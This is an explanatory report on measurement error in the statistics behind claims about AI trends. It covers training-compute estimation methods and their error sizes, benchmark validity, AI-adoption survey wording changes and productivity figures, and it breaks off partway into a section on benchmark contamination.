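# Measurement error in the statistics behind claims about AI trends

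## Which numbers stand behind claims about AI trends, and what can be wrong with them?

Claims about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing and spreading rest almost entirely on four kinds of statistics: estimates of the computation used to train AI models, scores on standard tests and the indices researchers build from those scores, surveys of how many firms and workers use AI, and official measures of productivity. All four contain measurement error, the difference between a recorded value and the true value. Some small errors determine the conclusion, while some large ones barely affect it.

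Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication. The usual claim about its growth comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models. According to its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced of their day) has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

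A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Epoch AI infers a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from results on many benchmarks. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses results on software tasks to estimate each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR expects the model to have a 50% chance of success. According to METR (2026), its original finding was that time horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025.

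The main official series on AI adoption in the United States is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which goes out to firms every two weeks. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of firms using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Productivity means output per hour worked, and claims about it tend to name a cause. The Standard's news report *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* said that productivity grew at an annualised 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025 "as businesses invested heavily in artificial intelligence".

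### Three bad scales

Suppose a man's weight stays at 70 kg for years, but his scale shows 69.1 kg one morning and 71.2 kg the next. This is random error. The readings scatter around his true weight, so averaging more of them reduces the error. If each reading is off by about 1 kg, independently of the others, the average of a hundred is off by only about 0.1 kg.

He replaces it with a scale that always reads 2 kg too high, so it shows 72 every time. Statisticians call this systematic error, or bias. The National Cancer Institute's *Types of Measurement Error*, a guide for researchers who ask people what they eat, explains that repeating a questionnaire neither removes nor reduces this kind of error. Researchers can correct for it by finding out how large the bias is and subtracting it. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement science, allows such a correction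 when the systematic error is known, though NIST, the US standards institute, adds that nobody can know it completely. A steady bias is fairly harmless for someone interested in change. If the man gains 3 kg, the reading rises from 72 to 75, which is the correct gain.

Now suppose the man's scale is correct on the day he buys it, but its error grows by 1 kg every year. If his weight stays at 70 kg, the scale shows 70, then 71, 72, 73 and 74, so after four years he appears to have gained 4 kg. This is drifting error. The definition in JCGM's *instrumental drift* requires that the reading change while the quantity being measured does not. The noisy scale can suggest a trend for a week or two until further readings dispel it, whereas further readings on the drifting scale seem to confirm the false trend. Drift can also hide a real trend. If the man were losing 1 kg a year, this scale would show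 70 throughout.

Drift can be sudden. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services"; since then it has asked about any business function. Measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok (2026), *AI and Employment*). If the two series are joined, adoption appears to nearly double, but most of that increase came from the new wording. The bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). This change seems to have had little effect. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists adoption at 24.6% of firms in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0%, which is within the series' normal variation.

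### Exact numbers that measure something else

A perfect scale would show that the man weighs 70.0 kg, but not whether he is fit. If he cites the reading as proof that he is, a better scale will not help. The problem is validity, which is whether a statistic measures what people cite it for, however precise it is.

Payment records can be correct to the cent and still give a biased estimate when a claim extends beyond the businesses they cover. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026. The data come from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) specifies that 55.9% of the US businesses in Ramp's own transaction sample made such a payment that month. The BTOS, which samples employers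 across the country and asks about use instead of payment, stood at about 24% in the same month. The 55.9% figure may have almost no error as a statement about businesses in Ramp's sample, but as an estimate for all American businesses it has a bias of unknown size.

Two different figures for AI adoption can both be correct. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees. The lower figure is the share of companies that use AI. The higher one is closer to the share of people who work at such a company, though it does not mean that 32% of workers use AI themselves.

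The productivity claim has a different weakness, because output per hour can rise for many reasons and the statistic does not separate them. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) notes that the official release gave no further detail on what drove the change. The size of the rise also depends on the period measured. The 3.6% figure is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives an increase of 2.1% over the whole year.

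Validity is the main difficulty with benchmarks, because nobody can observe "reasoning" directly and compare it with the score. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. They reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), most researchers treat a result and a capability as the same thing, for example by crediting a model that does well on mathematics problems with mathematical reasoning. Time horizons can be misread in a similar way. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human expert two hours. It does not mean that an AI system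 can work alone for two hours, a reading that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects. AI agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete.

### Growth factors, doubling times and errors "by a factor of 3"

One of the 2010 models in Epoch AI's data took 3.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, more than a trillion times as much. On a chart one metre tall with a linear scale and Grok 4 at the top, the 2010 model would sit less than a trillionth of a metre above the axis. Even a model with a hundredth of Grok 4's compute would be only a centimetre above it, so most of the earlier growth would be too small to see.

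On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by the same factor always covers the same distance, so the step from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> is as tall as the step from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>. Growth by a constant factor each year therefore appears as a straight line. If compute starts at C and grows by a factor of g every year, it reaches C × g<sup>t</sup> after t years. The logarithm of that is log C + t × log g, a line whose slope is log g.

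The growth factor g is the number a quantity is multiplied by each year. The doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log g, which is 5.2 months for g = 5. Some writers express the same slope in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, per year. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is about 0.7, so fivefold annual growth is about 0.7 OOM a year. METR published only the doubling time for its trend, and the other two figures in its row are calculated from it.

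| Trend | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models (Epoch AI) | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.7 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter (Epoch AI) | 2.5 | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Time horizon, original estimate (METR) | 3.3 | 7 months | 0.52 |
| AI chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

Changes in doubling time are easy to underestimate. A drop from 7 months to 4 raises the annual growth factor from 3.3 to 8.

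Errors in quantities like these are also best expressed as factors. If an estimate of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP may be off by a factor of 3 either way, the true value lies between about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That error is about half an order of magnitude, which is small on a chart that spans twelve, though it would make a measurement useless in most fields. At fivefold annual growth, the trend rises by a factor of 3 in roughly eight months. A bias that multiplies every estimate by 3 moves the whole line up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, just as a scale that reads 2 kg heavy adds the same amount to every weight.

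An error of a factor of 3 would make no sense for a percentage. An estimate of 25% of firms could then mean anything from 8% to 75%, and an estimate of 40% of large firms would have an impossible upper bound of 120%. Survey errors are therefore stated in percentage points, and a few points can matter a good deal.

### From raw record to rule

A raw record about AI usually passes through several people before anyone acts on it, becoming a published statistic and then feeding a fitted trend, a forecast and a rule. For training compute, the raw record is whatever developers disclose about a model, such as its size, its data or the chips they ran. Developers often do not state the compute plainly, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, so Epoch's staff estimate it and publish the estimate. A line through many estimates gives the fitted trend, and extending present trends gives a forecast. *Trends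 in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 103 to 306 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028. The European Union's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the law presumes that a model needs extra obligations.

Even official statistics change when their inputs are revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2025 from 4.9% to 5.2% because it had lowered its count of hours worked. It left its output figure unchanged.

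Published figures often carry a confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 90% or 95%. The interval describes random error, according to CTSpedia's *Random Error*, a reference for clinical researchers. It doesn't account for errors like those of the bathroom scales. Suppose the heavy scale is also noisy, by about 1 kg a reading. A hundred readings then give an average near 72 kg and a 95% interval of roughly 71.8 to 72.2 kg, which excludes the true weight of 70 kg. Another thousand readings would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. If the drifting scale has the same noise and is read a hundred times in each of five years, the fitted trend is a gain of 1 kg a year with an interval of about 0.94 to 1.06 kg, even though the true gain is zero.

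Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of training compute, a factor of 4 to 6 a year, describes uncertainty in the fitted trend. Random errors in the individual estimates widen the interval because they scatter the points around the line, but an error that grew steadily over the years would change the line's slope without widening the interval. The interval also can't account for models missing from the data. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones (those whose developers keep the model itself private), including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. The exact share means little because the sample is hand-picked, but the estimates are missing where a forecaster most needs them. Epoch AI's projection of around 30 models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027 counts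 only publicly announced, notable models whose compute it can estimate.

A single published statistic can also have an uncertainty interval. When METR added tasks to its test suite, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR also thinks that its human completion times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than a professional doing equivalent work in an ordinary job. Adding more tasks would narrow the interval further but would not correct that bias. Many benchmark results have no interval. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

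Forecasters can partly address these problems by looking at several trends at once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says one strength of extrapolation is that independent trend lines can corroborate one another. The trends must be independent, however, and 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record came from one METR programme, with shared tasks and methods. Costa does not conclude that forecasting is hopeless, but thinks it is a mistake to read a narrow uncertainty band as if it also covered changes in the test, how people ran it and where the data came from.

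A regulatory threshold is a single number, so when a forecast or an estimate is compared with one, even the narrow uncertainty range has usually been dropped. A model trained with 0.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP falls below the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and one trained with 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> falls above it, but an estimate accurate only to within a factor of 3 is too imprecise to distinguish them.

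## How accurate are estimates of the compute used to train AI models?

Estimates of training compute can be accurate to within 25% or off by a factor of 30, depending mostly on how much the developer discloses. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler (2026) charts notable models since 1950, mostly using Epoch AI's indirect estimates, and warns that these can be off by a factor of 30 or more.

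Epoch AI's staff can start from the chips that trained a model, from the model's size and data, or from its test scores.

### Chips and hours

Every AI chip has a peak speed, the number of operations per second it could perform if it never had to wait. Multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and by their peak speed gives the most arithmetic a training run could have contained. Real runs fall well short of this because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. The last factor is therefore utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves:

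training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Epoch AI works through the example of ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for one day. It did not state the number format, which is how many bits the chips use to store each number. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so the format determines the peak speed. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit numbers, the likely choice for a large company in 2020, which gives a peak of 125 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second. It also assumes a utilisation of 0.3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is

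2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

Only the figure of 2,500 V100-days came from OpenAI. At a utilisation of 0.5, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. If OpenAI had used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is about 16 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, the estimate would be roughly one-eighth as large.

Some estimates start from the cost of training, because dividing it by the hourly rent of a chip gives chip-hours. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Mistral Large, a French model, this way. Statements about training cost tend to be vague. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI derives an about ninefold range of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

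### Parameters and tokens

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training then requires a backward pass, a calculation of how to adjust each parameter, which costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

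C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If the model goes through its data more than once, D includes every pass. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the information, because nobody has to guess the utilisation.

The two methods can be compared for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 with unusually full documentation. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the same as the figure in Epoch AI's list of very large models. Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of work on Nvidia's H100 chips and a utilisation of 38% to 43%. The H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second, so the hardware method gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is 10%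 to 25% more than the formula's result, which is close enough for most purposes. The difference is perhaps because the reported hours include time lost to crashes and restarts.

The two methods agree less well on the original Transformer, the 2017 model whose design underlies today's language models. *Attention Is All You Need*, the Google paper that introduced it, puts the training compute of the larger version at 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI counts the same model's operations layer by layer and finds that a forward pass takes 3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP per token. Adding the backward pass triples that. Google trained the model for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all, so the total comes to 7.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, less than a third of the paper's figure.

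The gap comes from utilisation. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied eight P100 chips by 3.5 days and by 9.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second:

8 × 3.5 × 86,400 × 9.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> = 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

The developers described 9.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> as an estimate of the P100's sustained speed, but it is close to the chip's peak, so they in effect assumed a utilisation near 100%. With a utilisation of 30%, the hardware method gives 6.9 × 10<sup>18</sup>, almost exactly what Epoch AI counted. A figure reported by a developer can therefore be three times too high, although Epoch AI's guidelines treat directly reported values as leaving little room for error.

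For the Transformer, which has 213 million parameters, the short formula 6 × N × D gives 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, nearly 40% more than the layer-by-layer count. The formula overestimates because about 62 million of those parameters are in embedding tables, where the model looks up a stored list of numbers for each token without multiplying. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, such tables hold a tiny share of the parameters, so the error is negligible.

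### Test scores

When a developer discloses too little about either hardware or data, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's benchmark results, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. For each benchmark, the staff take models whose compute they know, plot score against compute and fit an S-shaped curve, because scores stay low at first and flatten out near the maximum. They then use the curve to convert the model's score into an estimate of its compute. The results differ between benchmarks, and the staff use the median as their final estimate.

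Epoch AI tested this by hiding known compute values and estimating them from the other models. For the last three rows, it hid the values for all the Llama 3 models at once.

| Hidden model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 |
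| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.9 |
| Llama 405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.7 |
| Llama 8B (family hidden) | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.5 |
| Llama 70B (family hidden) | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.2 |
| Llama 405B (family hidden) | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that uses no information about how a model was trained, but seven checks on a handful of models are weak evidence. The estimate for Llama 405B rose from 2.6 to 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> when smaller models in the same family were removed from the data. The test also included only models whose developers disclosed enough to calculate their compute, while the method is needed for models whose developers did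 not.

Five of the seven estimates were too high. Errors in that direction are to be expected because developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of compute, so a new model scores as well as an older one that used more. DeepSeek-V2 was very efficient for its time, which would explain the 4.6-fold overestimate. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to use the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was released later than the other models it was estimating, because the result would probably have been too high. It also does not use the method on reasoning models, which gain part of their score from extra computation when answering. Epoch AI advises against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates are themselves derived from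 benchmark scores.

### The size of each error

Most of the individual errors are between a factor of 1.5 and a factor of 10, and several of them lean one way.

| Source of error | Size (factor) | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown utilisation, if it lies between 0.3 and 0.5 | up to 1.7 | either way |
| Undisclosed number format | 4 for MedBERT, about 8 for ImageGPT | either way |
| Peak speed quoted with sparsity | 2 | too high |
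| Total parameters in place of active ones | 11 for DeepSeek-V2 | too high |
| Multiplication plus addition counted as one operation | 2 | too low |
| Embedding tables counted like other parameters | 1.4 for the 2017 Transformer | too high |

Typical utilisation for large distributed runs is 0.3 to 0.5, according to Epoch AI. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares published figures for large runs and finds less than twofold variation over six years. If that is right, errors from utilisation vary between runs but do not steadily rise or fall over time, so they have little effect on a trend. The typical range does not fit every case, though. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes only 0.15 to 0.35 for two Chinese companies. It models their hardware as Nvidia's H800, which has the same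 peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. For reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones, the paper's main text gives 0.05 to 0.20 and its appendix 0.01 to 0.10. Chips spend much of that stage generating text, which uses little of their arithmetic capacity.

The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for a week on a single V100 GPU. They reported neither the number format nor whether they used the chip's tensor cores (circuits specialised for AI arithmetic), and Epoch AI estimates that these missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4. Even a correct count would not distinguish between 8-bit and 32-bit operations, because Epoch AI counts each as one FLOP.

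Sparsity can easily cause errors in compute estimates. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 list 1,979 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, but that speed applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern, so that the chip can skip them. Training runs normally use dense calculations, for which the peak speed is half as high.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the model's parts, or experts, so the formula should include only the parameters active for a given token. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which about 21 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with active parameters, which matches the actual compute in the table of hidden models, and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with total parameters. Outsiders often don't know either parameter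 count for a closed model.

Errors multiply when they occur together. An estimate that uses a peak speed with sparsity and assumes a utilisation of 0.5, when the actual figure was 0.3, is 3.3 times too high.

Epoch AI sorts its database entries into three confidence classes, each representing a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, or one and a half orders of magnitude. A Speculative estimate of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP therefore has a 90% interval from 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. An entry's class describes the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute estimate may be more precise than the class indicates.

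### GPT-4, GPT-5 and the loss of disclosure

OpenAI has never published the compute, hardware or data it used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data examined by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each A100 peaks at 312 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second, so 25,000 of them running at full speed for 95 days would perform 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which corresponds to about 33% utilisation.

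If the leak is accurate, this estimate cannot be far off. Utilisation between 0.3 and 0.5 and a run of 90 to 100 days give a range of 1.8 to 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The leak itself is the larger source of doubt, and Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate. The real uncertainty for such a much-studied model is probably well under a factor of 10, but Epoch AI's classes are coarse. The Speculative class's factor of 31 would allow GPT-4 to have used 6.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, an implausible figure that exceeds what Grok 4 used two years later.

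If the leaked figure for GPT-4 were wrong, several neighbouring points on the chart would look wrong too, and averaging them would not remove the error. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said that it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which by Epoch AI's estimate would be 8.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Epoch AI listed 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> instead, because the weaker Inflection-2 had already used that much. It also supports its benchmark-based estimate for Claude 3 Opus by noting that the model's training compute was similar to GPT-4's.

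The training compute of GPT-5, released in August 2025, is even harder to estimate. Training now has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning, which teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. An estimate that ignored post-training was then only about 1% too low. With reasoning models, however, post-training compute began to grow much faster than pre-training compute.

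Developers seldom disclose how much text a model generates during reinforcement learning, so outsiders have no token count to put in the formula. If this stage adds between 10% and 200% to the compute of pre-training, the total is between 1.1 and 3 times the pre-training figure, and the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 even if the pre-training figure is exact. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous large model, but says the exact numbers are uncertain.

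Epoch AI's list of very large models gives no compute estimate for some models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where estimates exist, they can differ about tenfold. By some accounts, xAI has completed a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, while other estimates are closer to 10<sup>26</sup>. The publication Transformer considers the higher claim dubious.

Outsiders know more about a company's total computing capacity than about the compute used in any single training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The top of that interval is less than twice the bottom, a much narrower range than for most models' training compute. But the estimate gives only a loose upper limit on the compute used in a training run.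 At a utilisation of 0.4, that many chips could perform about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI also needs the chips to run experiments and serve about a billion users.

### What counts as training?

Even with full disclosure, estimates may not measure the same thing, because databases, researchers and laws define training compute differently. The main figure in Epoch AI's database covers pre-training, including that of any pre-trained model used as a component. The database lists fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, in a separate column. Denain and Wu, who also use Epoch AI's data, count both pre-training and post-training. The difference was trivial when post-training used 1% of the compute.

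A model's training compute also depends on whether the total includes the compute behind synthetic data. A developer can train a model on text written by a larger one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger. Suppose a model used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in its own training and learned from the output of a model that used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Its training compute is 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by one definition and 5.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> by the other, an elevenfold difference even if both models' compute is measured exactly.

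Companies also use compute to test ideas at smaller scales, generate data and train models they never release, all before starting the run that produces a named model. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research and development (R&D) compute. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from stock-market listing documents and estimated the cost of the final runs from published details of the models. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. At OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion.

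These percentages are uncertain too. About 40% of MiniMax's training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost has a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind them. All the shares are measured in money, and because experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, the final runs' share of FLOP would be somewhat larger. Even after any plausible correction for utilisation, a figure for the final run leaves out most of what a company spends on the computation behind its models.

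Whether OpenAI scaled up compute between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 depends on whether the estimate covers only the final training run or all of development, both of which are reasonable measures. GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its whole development probably used more, as Epoch AI points out, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

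Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that the final training run has become a poor guide to what a model can do. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but much of it now goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his December essay. Some information about that split is beginning to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* shares three measurements, one of which is compute allocation.

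### Fivefold growth, and the models it leaves out

Epoch AI's headline estimate is that the training compute of the top five language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI puts the total increase over the period at about 10,000-fold.

The largest models are not always the best, however. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of at most about 1.6-fold a year, whereas fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by 56 over the same period. Some of the biggest runs produced models that did not clearly beat their rivals, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. The fivefold rate therefore fairly describes the growth of the largest known runs but overstates the growth in compute used to build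 the leading models of 2023 to 2025.

The trend also omits every model whose training compute nobody has estimated. Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of all models are missing from the Our World in Data chart for this reason, including almost every leading model of the past year. The latest points on the trend therefore come only from developers that disclosed something. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. One more year of fivefold growth would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but outsiders cannot tell whether any company has trained a model that large.

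Spending offers a rough cross-check that does not depend on estimates for individual models. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, and says OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. AI chips' performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, so total compute would be growing roughly sixfold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI. Both rates are close to fivefold. But these totals include compute used to serve customers, and its share has been rising. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, while R&D had the larger share in 2024. Compute for final training runs could therefore easily have grown more slowly than the totals.

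In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish provided a rare check on recent guesses, writing that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and in many cases much less. That figure includes post-training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

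McCandlish's statement does not directly contradict Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Claude Opus 4, since that model dates from 2025. Epoch AI based the estimate on the model's size relative to related models and considered anything from 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> likely. The lower half of that range now looks somewhat more plausible, although better algorithms could also explain how later models performed better with less compute.

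Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed guesses about the size of AI models, revised his own figures in a reply to backslashN. He had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series at 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and he now considers a figure about a quarter of that. Two sets of plausible assumptions about parameters and training tokens can produce a gap this large. He first guessed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. His new guess of 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter gives 7.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. He had also assumed 8-bit numbers, and now thinks that Anthropic used 16-bit.

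McCandlish gave an upper limit for most models but did not name the exceptions. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>, and that Opus 5.5 may have too.

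## How much does leaked test material inflate benchmark scores?

A benchmark score can be too high because of contamination, which is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. When researchers contaminate models on purpose, scores usually rise by 3 to 20 percentage points. Checks on leading models have often found much less inflation, and sometimes none, though most of these checks would miss some kinds of leak.

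### How test items reach training data

Test material leaks most simply when it is copied directly into training data. Developers train models on text from across the web, where people post benchmarks along with their answers, and copies also end up in curated datasets. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. In the part used for reinforcement learning, they found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, according to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). The scores Anthropic reported came from a separate set of questions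 that the model had not been trained on.

A training example can leak a test item without sharing any of its wording. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, and they call training on such examples soft contamination. For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data for the language model Olmo 3 contains a different program that does the same job. The researchers searched about 260 GB of this data for the passages closest in meaning to each test item and had a language model judge whether they were duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site.

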